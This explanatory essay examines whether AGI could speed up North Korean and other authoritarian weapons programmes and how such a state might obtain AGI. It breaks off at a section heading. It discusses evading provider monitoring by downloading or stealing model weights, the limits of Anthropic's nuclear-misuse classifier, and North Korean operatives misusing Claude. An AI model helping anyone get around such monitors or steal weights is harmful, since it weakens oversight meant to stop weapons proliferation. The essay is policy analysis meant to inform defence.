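# Could AGI speed up nuclear and hypersonic weapons in North Korea and other authoritarian states?

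## The argument and the states it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. Since 2024, several writers on AI and national security have argued that a government with such systems could do years or decades of weapons research in a short time. The worry is that a dictator could acquire new nuclear weapons, or missiles that defences cannot stop, before other countries had time to respond. North Korea is the usual example. It is poor, already nuclear-armed, and hostile to the United States and South Korea, and one family has ruled it since 1948. If the argument is sound, it matters for policy because it might seem to justify stopping such a government in advance, by force if nothing else works.

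An early version of the argument appears in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of such a lead. A US-led coalition with equipment some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. He also warns that "rogue states" could use superintelligence to threaten annihilation, and that North Korea or Iran could get it by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, unless AI companies guard them.

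Aschenbrenner's argument supports the nuclear and hypersonic case less than readers might expect. His North Korean example is biological weapons. The US government believes that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme but only a "limited ability" to engineer organisms genetically. He suggests that the main constraint is a small circle of top scientists, and asks what happens when millions of superintelligences remove it. A nuclear programme also needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which extra scientists do not by themselves produce. He speculates about far larger nuclear arsenals and undetectable means of delivery, in a sentence that begins with "perhaps". He puts hypersonic missiles among the technologies where leadership is "highly desirable, but not strictly necessary", because a country that falls behind in one or two of them can make up for it elsewhere.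 The crushing advantage in his Gulf War comparison belongs to whoever is ahead, and a state running a stolen copy of the AI on a modest number of chips would still be behind the United States.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) Some of the weapons they imagine, such as a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure, would let a state subdue its rivals while leaving nuclear deterrence in place. Others, such as a way to find every submarine at sea, would upset the nuclear balance. Nearly all of this discussion concerns the superpowers, which the three writers expect to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They group "small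 pariah states" with terrorist groups as "rogue actors", and the dangers they associate with rogue actors are engineered pathogens and attacks on infrastructure.

Mitre (2025), of the research institute RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts build dangerous weapons, act as an independent force in the world, or cause instability while countries race to build it. North Korea's weapons scientists do not fit neatly into this list. They are already experts, and a wonder weapon (Mitre's example is a devastating first cyberattack) seems to require a country at the front of the field.

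### Five premises

So the argument about nuclear and hypersonic weapons in unaccountable hands combines parts of several others. Set out in full it has five premises:

1. Such a state can get AGI.
2. AGI would greatly speed up its weapons work.
3. The new weapons would change what the state can do to others.
4. Weak accountability makes it likelier that the ruler would use the weapons, or threaten to.
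5. Outsiders can prevent this at an acceptable cost.

Besides theft, Premise 1 covers a government building its own model, renting access to one, or using an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. A government that has the weights still needs compute, meaning the chips and chip time used to train or run AI. A state under sanctions may find the chips harder to get than the weights.

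Premise 2 depends on what holds a weapons programme back. AGI should help a great deal if the programme is short of ideas and calculations, but less if it is short of fissile material, factories or test flights. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and can hardly pass on in writing, falls somewhere in between, and how well an AI could supply it is an open question.

A faster programme is dangerous only if the weapons it produces make a difference, which is premise 3. The delivery system (the missile, aircraft or submarine that carries a warhead to its target) can matter more than the warhead. A hypersonic weapon is a missile or glider that manoeuvres within the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Ordinary long-range missiles also travel that fast, so the manoeuvring sets it apart. Whether a hypersonic weapon makes a difference depends on the defences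 it has to get past. It also matters whether a new weapon gives a country second-strike capability, meaning its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. A state that gains this capability changes its position far more than one that adds a hundred warheads to a force that can already survive an attack.

In premise 4, accountability means the power of voters, courts, parliaments, parties or officers to stop or punish a leader. It is weakest in personalist regimes, which are dictatorships where one leader, rather than a party or the army, holds the decisive power. Accountability varies a good deal among dictatorships, so calling a state "authoritarian" does not show how accountable its leader is.

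Premise 5 covers everything from tighter security at AI companies to war. A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas a pre-emptive attack hits an enemy believed to be about to strike. Bombing a country because AGI might one day improve its missiles would be preventive. The usual argument for a preventive attack is based on a commitment problem, in which a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rivals may prefer to fight now.

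The danger is real only if the first four premises are all true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. That is still high where nuclear war is concerned, so a defender of the argument can concede some doubt about each premise. If the fifth premise is false, the danger remains, but the argument for the remedy fails.

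Calling a country a "rogue state" does not establish premise 4, though people often use the phrase as if it did. It is a political label with no legal definition, for a government said to defy international rules and threaten others. US officials made it common in the 1990s, chiefly for Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration revived it. Critics object that the US reserves the label for its enemies. India, Israel and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and US officials do not usually call any of them rogue. The label also suggests recklessness, which is different from hostility. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) quotes US intelligence agencies' view that Kim Jong Un sees his nuclear weapons as a "guarantor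 of regime security". A ruler with that motive may be brutal but still careful to avoid actions that would threaten his survival.

### Three kinds of state

What AGI could add to a weapons program depends on what the government already has. North Korea has little money, but it has nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them. Because it is already a nuclear power, the gains would have to come from a larger arsenal, more reliable long-range missiles, or forces that an enemy could not destroy on the ground.

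Iran had not built a nuclear weapon when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, raised the alarm in June 2025 over its stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (UN News, 2025). Premise 3 is easy to defend for a state in that position, because a first bomb changes more than a hundredth bomb does. Premise 2 is harder to defend, because US intelligence agencies still judged in early 2025 that Iran's leaders had not ordered a weapon, and a better research tool does not settle that decision. But it could shorten the time between the decision and the weapon, which is the time outsiders have to react.

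Russia and China are different again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that in January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 620. China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. But according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the US stockpile. Russia and China also already field hypersonic weapons. More warheads or faster gliders would probably change little between powers that can already destroy one another, but a reliable way to find submarines or an effective missile defence could change a great deal. China also has its own AI developers, so premise 1 does not depend on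 theft in its case.

Russia's experience is a reason for caution about premise 2. Its new heavy intercontinental missile, the Sarmat, is more than eight years behind schedule, and most of its test launches have failed. Kristensen and Korda say the problems in Russia's nuclear modernisation are likely due to sanctions, poor performance by industry and the competing demands of the war in Ukraine. Better engineering advice might have prevented some of the failures, but it would not have lifted the sanctions or freed factory capacity taken up by the war. On premise 5, a preventive attack on either country would mean war with an opponent that can certainly retaliate, so the military version of the argument applies only to smaller states.

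### North Korea's arsenal in late 2026

Nobody outside the North Korean leadership knows how many warheads the country has. The SIPRI chapter gives the most widely used estimate, and the Congressional Research Service cites a similar one from non-governmental experts. *When North Korea Can Strike America* (De Angelis, 2026) adds a growth rate, which it credits to South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, gave a vaguer figure in Seoul in April (Euronews, 2026). Governments seldom give numbers, partly because doing so can look like recognising North Korea as a nuclear power. In August 2026, however, President Trump and South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave figures within a day of each other (*N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons*, The Korea Times, 2026). The highest estimate comes from Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute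 for Defense Analyses (KIDA), a South Korean state think tank (*North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, Jung, 2025).

| Estimate by | Source | Weapons | Material and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sang-kyu, November 2025 | Jung | 127 to 150 | About 200 weapons by 2030, over 400 by 2040 |
| SIPRI, January 2026 | Kristensen and Korda | About 60 | Material for at least 90 |
| Rafael Grossi, April 2026 | Euronews | "A few dozen" | "Very serious increase" in capability |
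| Pacific Forum, April 2026 | De Angelis | No count | Material for 50 to 100; 15 to 20 more warheads a year |
| Non-governmental experts, May 2026 | Congressional Research Service | About 50 | Material for up to 90 |
| President Trump, August 2026 | The Korea Times | 57 | None given |
| Ahn Gyu-back, August 2026 | The Korea Times | 80 to 120 | None given |

The estimates differ partly because some count assembled warheads and others count the warheads that the country has material for, and partly because outsiders lack access. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and works from satellite images and open sources, including photographs in the North's state media, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* explains. SIPRI's analysts combine calculations of how much fissile material the country has produced with its test history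 and the missiles that outsiders can see, a process SIPRI has described as "fraught with uncertainty".

Even if analysts agreed on how much fissile material North Korea has, they could still disagree on how many weapons it could make, because some types need more material than others. *Fissile Material and Nuclear Force Structure in North Korea*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, estimates that the stock North Korea may have had at the end of 2023 could have yielded 21 to 23 thermonuclear warheads plus 51 to 165 simpler ones. The total from that one stock therefore ranges from 72 to 188.

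The biggest disagreement is over uranium. Plutonium comes from the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where outsiders can watch the reactor from above, and *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), puts the stock within a fairly narrow range of 66 to 81 kilograms. Outsiders can learn much less about the output of enrichment plants. In Lee Sang-kyu's count, 115 to 131 of the weapons use uranium and only 15 to 19 use plutonium, so his high total depends mostly on production that nobody outside can measure. According to i24NEWS's *South Korea estimates North Korea holds up to 120 nuclear warheads*, the defence minister, Ahn, told lawmakers that his own figure rested on estimated plutonium output, which is puzzling given how few plutonium weapons Lee counts. Ahn later attributed the figure to private research, so it deserves less weight than a minister's statement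 normally would.

The estimates agree more closely on how fast the arsenal is growing than on its size. Lee Sang-kyu's projection for 2030 implies roughly 10 to 15 additional weapons a year, close to the president's 15 to 20. Kim claimed in June 2026 that capacity to produce weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to state media remarks carried in ANI's *Kim Jong Un Vows Exponential Nuclear Arsenal Expansion* (2026). The IAEA cannot confirm that figure, but its August report identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon and an enlarged one at Kangson, near the capital. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites* (2026) reports that Kim toured production sites and the nuclear weapons institute again on 25 November. A week later, Zwirko's *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2026) reported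 satellite evidence of a large new building beside the main reactor. According to Bae's *North's Operational Nuclear Warheads Up Considerably* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, Shin Seung-ki, another KIDA researcher, told a forum in Seoul on 2 December that the number of usable warheads had risen considerably.

All this growth has come from conventional effort, mainly new buildings and more equipment. Anyone who predicts that AGI will cause a jump has to show what it would add to a programme already expanding about as fast as its plants allow.

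The Congressional Research Service lists North Korean short- and medium-range missiles that can reach South Korea and Japan, intermediate-range missiles that may reach Guam, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that US intelligence considers able to reach the whole United States. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and could have 50 by 2035. Many of the newer missiles burn solid fuel, which makes them easier to maintain and move. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, the last and largest in September 2017.

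In spring 2026, North Korea had yet to demonstrate several missile capabilities. De Angelis notes that it had flown its ICBMs only on steep paths that fell short of their full range, and had not shown that a warhead would survive re-entry. President Lee thought re-entry might be the last critical step. A June 2024 test of a missile with several warheads appears to have failed, although North Korea declared it a success. The country tested a hypersonic glider in 2025, and some analysts place that work at an early stage. NTI lists no submarine-launched missile as operational. These judgements predate the October 2026 missile test, but they still show that outside help, whether from people or AI, would be most useful for making long-range missiles dependable, more so than for adding warheads.

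### Russian help

North Korea already has help from Russia. RUSI's *Evaluating Russian Support for North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* traces the relationship back to the 1960s, when the Soviet Union helped to build a research reactor at Yongbyon. After the Soviet collapse, North Korea recruited some of the scientists who had lost their jobs, and between 2016 and 2020 an official at its Moscow embassy obtained missile know-how from Russian specialists. North Korea has also stolen from Russia. In a 2023 Microsoft report on North Korean hacking of defence industries, Russia was the most frequent target, with 14 per cent of the recorded attacks.

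The war in Ukraine turned limited cooperation between Russia and North Korea into an alliance. Crawford and colleagues estimate that North Korea has contributed 16,000 soldiers, 15 million artillery shells and hundreds of ballistic missiles and launch systems. In June 2024 the two governments signed a partnership treaty that includes a mutual defence clause and a promise of joint research. Russia's contribution in return is harder to establish, but in April 2025 the commander of US forces in Korea said that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile technology, expertise and materials.

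The clearest sign is missile accuracy. Ukrainian sources first reported that North Korean missiles missed by one to three kilometres, but by early 2025 they reported misses of 50 to 100 metres. Chatham House's *North Korea’s military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (2026) offers several possible explanations, including Russian guidance components, better targeting data, and improvements that North Korean engineers made themselves after seeing how the missiles performed. *Comprehensive But Not Limitless*, from the US-based National Committee on North Korea, also rates Russian help with short-range missiles as probable. It mentions Kyiv's far larger claim that Russia is passing on low-yield nuclear weapons and submarine launch systems. Ukraine is at war with both countries and has strong reason to stress the worst, so that claim needs independent support.

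A missile submarine that could hide at sea would bring North Korea closer to a second-strike capability. *Russia Supports North Korea's Nuclear and Missile Programmes*, a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), reports that South Korean intelligence believes Russia sent reactor, turbine and cooling systems for a nuclear-powered submarine in 2025, though the type and age of the reactor are unclear. Experts cited in 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) disagree on whether Russia supplied whole reactors or only parts. Lee Sang-kyu estimates that North Korea would need at least ten years to develop a suitable reactor on its own, and successful Russian help could bring the submarine's deployment forward by several years. This is the kind of acceleration people fear from AGI, but it would come from finished hardware, which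 an AI model cannot supply.

It is unclear how long Russia's help will last. Crawford and colleagues think Russia could easily turn against North Korea's nuclear programme again if the war ended and it no longer needed the shells but wanted better relations with the West. But in April 2026, the two governments announced another military cooperation agreement, for 2027 to 2031.

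## How such a state could get AGI, and how each route might be closed

North Korea could get AGI without inventing it. Once a company has trained such a system, a government can try to copy, rent or steal it, or ask an ally for it, and all of these are easier than the original research. No single measure blocks all four routes. For example, a filter on a company's servers has no effect on a model that someone has already downloaded.

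### North Korea's own AI work

The ruling Workers' Party set North Korea's direction for the next five years at its Ninth Congress in February 2026. Vu (2026), in *North Korea’s Risky Bet on Military AI* in The Diplomat, reports that North Korea used the congress to emphasise AI in its armed forces for the first time. The plan covers every service, including the Strategic Force, which operates the nuclear missiles. Few details are public. According to 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026), the published report on the congress had significantly fewer military specifics than the report on the previous one in 2021. Planning may have started months earlier. Daily NK's *From drones to nukes North Korea pushes AI military modernization plan* says that in August 2025 the General Staff ordered all services to draw up plans for AI-based combat systems, though the story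 rests on one anonymous military source.

These plans are for drones, target recognition and faster decisions in battle, and have little to do with AGI. Yu Yong-weon, a South Korean lawmaker on the parliamentary defence committee, says in The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* that the North's attack drones "likely have rudimentary AI" that learns the shapes of targets. A drone like that runs a small program trained for one job, and nobody could use it to design a missile. Vu mainly worries that North Korea might let AI launch nuclear weapons when commanders lose contact with the leadership, and that an AI with poor training data could mistake a broken radio link for an attack. That danger is serious and could arrive well before AGI.

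Vu thinks North Korea has enough skilled people to develop AI but too few chips and too little electricity. In 2024 it generated 4.2 per cent as much electricity as South Korea, which generates roughly 600 terawatt-hours a year. That is about 25 terawatt-hours, or an average of slightly under 3 gigawatts for the whole country. The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt each.

North Korea's universities turn out good programmers, and some of its scientists have studied in China or published machine-learning papers with Chinese colleagues. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) cites reports that the country's main foreign intelligence service is setting up AI research units, such as Research Center 227, close to these universities. But a defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*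 lists limited international exchange and internet access as obstacles, along with hardware. That seems right, because much of what it takes to train a leading model is tacit knowledge that is hard to learn from published papers, and most of the people who have it work in a few companies in the United States and China.

### Training a model at home

A state that wants to train a leading model needs a very large number of advanced chips in one place. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. North Korea, Iran and Russia share the remaining 18 per cent or so with every other country.

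Export controls are meant to keep things this way. The United States bans sales of advanced chips to North Korea and restricts sales to China, and Vu judges that the controls stop North Korea from getting enough chips for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. But smuggling can be large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. North Korean buyers could probably divert one per cent of a flow that size, or $30 million worth of chips, without anyone noticing.

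Thirty million dollars' worth of chips is still far too little to train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips running together for months on a steady power supply. Such a site is also hard to hide and easy to bomb. Export controls are therefore most effective against training at home, but they can only delay it. Developers learn every year to get the same performance from less compute, so a stock of chips that is too small when AGI first appears might be large enough several years later. The leaders would also have advanced by then, since the AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

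North Korea would probably not train its own model anyway. 38 North describes the country's operators as opportunists who usually take the easiest option, such as reusing open-source projects from GitHub with few changes. A government with that habit has little reason to use scarce chips and electricity to train a model it can download.

### Downloading an open-weight model

Downloading a model costs almost nothing and can be done without the developer knowing who did it. But open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less on several measures. The best open models that need a data centre are no further behind, and presumably closer. If the gap stays the same, North Korea could have the weights of an AGI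 about a year after the first company builds one.

The real gap might be longer, because the measures include exam-style tests, and two models with the same exam score can differ a good deal on a research project that lasts for months. Developers may also stop publishing weights once their models become valuable or dangerous enough. But open-weight models can already do serious work outside exams. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox web browser for about $1,000 each. North Korea's hackers would value that skill for its own sake, and could also use it to try to steal a better model.

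A government can close this route only by limiting what developers release, for example by requiring tests before publication or banning releases of models above some level of ability. Any limit has to work the first time, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. It also has to work everywhere, because one developer in a permissive country could supply everybody. An American law does not bind a Chinese developer, and Stewart calls China's AI industry "heavily open-weight", so a ban would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

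A partial alternative is to publish the model but leave dangerous knowledge out of it. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, mentions removing certain information from models as a possible safeguard, but notes that researchers do not yet know how well filtering the training data works. Filtering would help most against terrorists, who lack the knowledge. North Korea's weapons scientists already know the sensitive facts. They would want AGI for extra labour and general skill in physics, engineering and programming, which no developer is going to filter out.

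### Using a commercial model under a false identity

North Koreans already use commercial AI. The best-documented users are IT workers who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their pay home. 38 North reports that they use language models to write their CVs and answer technical questions during interviews, and that from the third quarter of 2025 they increasingly used AI to disguise their faces and voices. One worker used a chatbot throughout an interview with an AI-focused organisation, and about 20 other companies showed interest in the same person that day, all for jobs in AI development. Outsiders cannot check this case because it comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, but it is consistent with what AI companies have disclosed. Anthropic said in August 2025 that North Korean operatives, including some who could not otherwise write basic code, had used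 its Claude models to get and keep jobs at large American technology companies.

The same 38 North paper says that state hacking groups use AI to write and debug malicious code and to make deceptive emails more convincing. Hacking brings in far more money than the IT workers' salaries. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts ever recorded. North Korea's hackers were already stealing large sums before they had AI. Not all of the money goes to weapons, since the IT workers' earnings also pay for ports and other infrastructure.

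There is good evidence that North Korea uses commercial models for fraud and hacking, but the published cases do not show it using them for nuclear or missile research. It has a strong reason to be careful. A weapons scientist who puts a real problem to a commercial model sends it to a foreign company's servers, where employees might read it and pass it to American intelligence. A few general questions would reveal little, but using AI models as full-time warhead researchers would expose the whole programme, and the company could cut off access at any time.

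AI companies try to close this route by verifying customers' identities and monitoring for misuse. The identity checks have to catch an opponent with years of practice at using false identities. Monitoring has a better chance of working because it is based on what customers do, which a false name doesn't hide. The most relevant example is a nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

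Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company and the NNSA built a tool to detect conversations about nuclear weapons development. Government staff first spent a year testing in a secure environment whether Claude models would give dangerous help. The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish these conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept its secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

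The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct, so nearly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been harmful and only about 80 harmless. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but a classifier that wrongly flags 3 or 4 per cent of harmless conversations could still score perfectly on 80 prompts by luck. Even a low false-alarm rate matters in real traffic, because almost every conversation is harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned weapons development and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

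Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Some of the alarms it raised in use were false. When events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some of those conversations, but a second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless talk about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending suspicious prompts without knowing it was running. It seems to work reasonably well as a tool for watching one company's customers.

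But Anthropic's classifier can only screen conversations that pass through the company's servers. When someone runs a downloaded or stolen model on their own chips, no company can screen what they ask it. Anthropic has offered its approach to other AI companies, but they are free to ignore it, and even if they all adopted it, it would not cover models run this way.

The safeguards described in *Nuclear safeguards for AI* are meant to keep dangerous technical knowledge from people who lack it, which also makes them a poor fit for North Korea. *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, points out that North Korea got the bomb without a chatbot's help. Frontier Model Forum calls nuclear material, rather than knowledge, the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor. Its experts had in mind thieves and saboteurs at civilian sites, but a government with enrichment plants can already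 make its own material. Such a government would mostly want help with engineering that also has ordinary industrial uses, and a filter that blocked such help would block many legitimate customers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has no separate category for nuclear weapons either. The four catastrophic risks it assesses are sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. The most relevant here is automated research, which Anthropic says could "disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far from fully automating such research. That judgement is already dated, because by November Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

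### Stealing the weights

A successful theft would give North Korea the best model in the world immediately, with no monitoring of how it was used. Aschenbrenner worried about this route, and North Korea has many of the skills for it. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026) reports an allegation that hackers linked to North Korea planted malicious code in a globally used open-source program on 31 March. Such an attack can reach every company that installs the program, including AI companies and their suppliers.

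North Korea could also steal a model through its IT workers. According to 38 North, some of them have permission to steal intellectual property from their employers, and some seek out jobs at AI companies. Once hired, they are already inside the company's outer defences. But the paper documents theft of proprietary technology in general, sometimes followed by extortion, and gives no example of North Korea taking the weights of a leading model. North Korea's success in stealing cryptocurrency does not prove that it could steal weights. A thief can move a fortune in cryptocurrency with a few short messages, but the weights of a leading model are an enormous file, and a company can watch for any large transfer out of its systems.

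Laboratories can make model weights much harder to steal by limiting who can access them, checking staff and suppliers, and controlling what leaves the network. The *Risk Report* lists controls against weight theft among the stronger protections that Anthropic gives its more capable models, but it does so under the threat from individuals or small groups with limited resources who want chemical or biological weapons. Protections that stop a small group might not stop an intelligence service that can spend years on one target and place its own people inside the company.

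Companies also have commercial reasons not to lock a model away. They earn money by running it for customers in many data centres, which leaves more copies to guard. A thief needs to succeed only once, so this route should be judged by the least secure company with a good enough model, rather than by the best-protected laboratory. Security that arrives a year after the first AGI may also be too late, because somebody may already have stolen the model.

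Even so, better security is probably the most useful of the five measures. It costs little compared with any military option, and it works against criminals and rival powers as well as North Korea. A laboratory or a single government can also adopt it without the treaty that a worldwide limit on releases would require.

### Help from China or Russia

Russia has helped North Korea with missiles and probably with submarine reactors, so it might help with AI too, but the evidence so far is thin. Vu expects North Korea to train its military AI on Russian battlefield data from Ukraine, though the amount depends on how much Russia is willing to share. The data would help with recognising targets in a land war but not with designing weapons. RUSI's *How North Korea is Modernising its Defence* describes a military that is modernising rapidly with resources from its arrangement with Russia, but this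 refers to the armed forces in general. Russia could pass on smuggled chips or a stolen model, but it has few advanced chips to spare and its AI industry does not match America's or China's.

China has much more to give, with the second-largest share of the world's AI compute and some of the best developers of open-weight models. It could let North Korean scientists use a model on servers in China without handing over the weights. Foreign intelligence services would find this much harder to detect than a shipment of chips. The Chinese government would see what the scientists asked and could switch off the service at any time. The arrangement might suit China, because North Korea would then depend on it for one more thing.

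China may not want to help North Korea get AGI. A stronger North Korean arsenal gives the United States a reason to send more forces to the region, and gives South Korea and Japan a reason to consider nuclear weapons of their own. China wants neither outcome, and it gains nothing from a neighbour that needs its protection less. These interests are the main obstacle on this route, and they are likely to last longer than any particular sanction.

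Sanctions already cover such help. A 2016 UN Security Council resolution required governments to suspend nearly all scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea's official representatives. But enforcement depends on the two governments that would be breaking it, and both have a veto in the Council. In March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel of experts that had reported on sanctions violations for 15 years.

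Diplomacy with China looks more promising than pressure on Russia. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s despite their bitter rivalry, because neither wanted many more countries to have the bomb. The United States and China could reach a similar understanding on AGI that covers both direct help and the release of open weights, but they might not do so in time. The superpowers agreed on the treaty more than 20 years after the first nuclear explosion, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a year at most.

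### From one copy to a research staff

A state with an AGI model would need many chips to turn it into a research staff, because each copy uses some of a chip's capacity. A single copy is like one skilled colleague who never sleeps, and the fear about weapons is of thousands working at once. The essay *Counting AGIs* makes the general point that if AGI is expensive to run, the world just after its arrival would be "virtually unchanged", because only a few copies could work at once.

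Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents could run at the same time on all the AI chips that factories could produce from 2025 to 2027. An agent works 168 hours a week and a full-time employee about 40, so one agent works as many hours as roughly four people. By this rough estimate, the chips could supply as many hours of work as 140 million to 700 million full-time workers if they ran today's best models, or about 8 billion if they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model.

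To find what one state could run, multiply these totals by its share of the chips:

workers' worth of hours = (value of the state's chips ÷ value of all the chips) × total for all the chips

The table uses an assumed value of roughly $2 trillion for all the chips over the three years, based on Li and Bye's statement that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. The last column uses an invented running cost for the first AGI, 100 times that of today's best models, only to show how much depends on that cost.

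| Value of the state's chips | Share of all chips | Today's best models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | An AGI 100 times as costly as today's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 140 to 700 workers | 8,000 workers | 1 to 7 workers |
| $20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,400 to 7,000 | 80,000 | 14 to 70 |
| $200 million | 1 in 10,000 | 14,000 to 70,000 | 800,000 | 140 to 700 |

Compute limits how many copies of an AGI a state can run, but the limit is looser than it seems. Twenty million dollars, a little over one per cent of what North Korea took from Bybit, would buy a few hundred top chips. These need about a megawatt of power, which even North Korea can supply. If AGI needs no more compute than today's best models, a modest operation to smuggle in those chips could support thousands of copies working as researchers. If it needs 100 times as much, the same chips would support a few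 dozen, which would add little to an established weapons programme.

The table overstates North Korea's capacity in two ways. It counts hours of work without accounting for quality, and today's models are not AGI. It also assumes that the state gets the newest chips at the normal price, but smugglers charge extra and often have older stock. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A country stuck with old hardware therefore falls behind faster than the chips' official speeds suggest.

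High running costs would not keep AGI from such a state for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year.

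*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline in price, five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 13-fold a year, an AGI that costs 100 times too much becomes affordable in about 22 months. At fivefold, it takes just under three years. Both delays are short compared with the time it takes to build a reactor or an enrichment plant.

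These price falls would not reach every user equally, because they come partly from newer chips and partly from newer models that do the same work with less computing. A stolen model stays as expensive to run as it was on the day of the theft, unless its new owners make it more efficient. A state that downloads each new open-weight model benefits from other people's research for free. North Korea might therefore gain more in the end from repeated downloading than from one major theft, and downloading is also the route outsiders have the fewest ways to close.

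If open-weight models stay about a year behind and running costs take another year or two to fall, North Korea could have a large research staff of AIs two or three years after the first company does. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of about that length could be decisive in war. The United States, South Korea and Japan would have those years to use AGI on their own defences, at a scale North Korea could not match.

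## How much AGI could speed up a nuclear weapons programme

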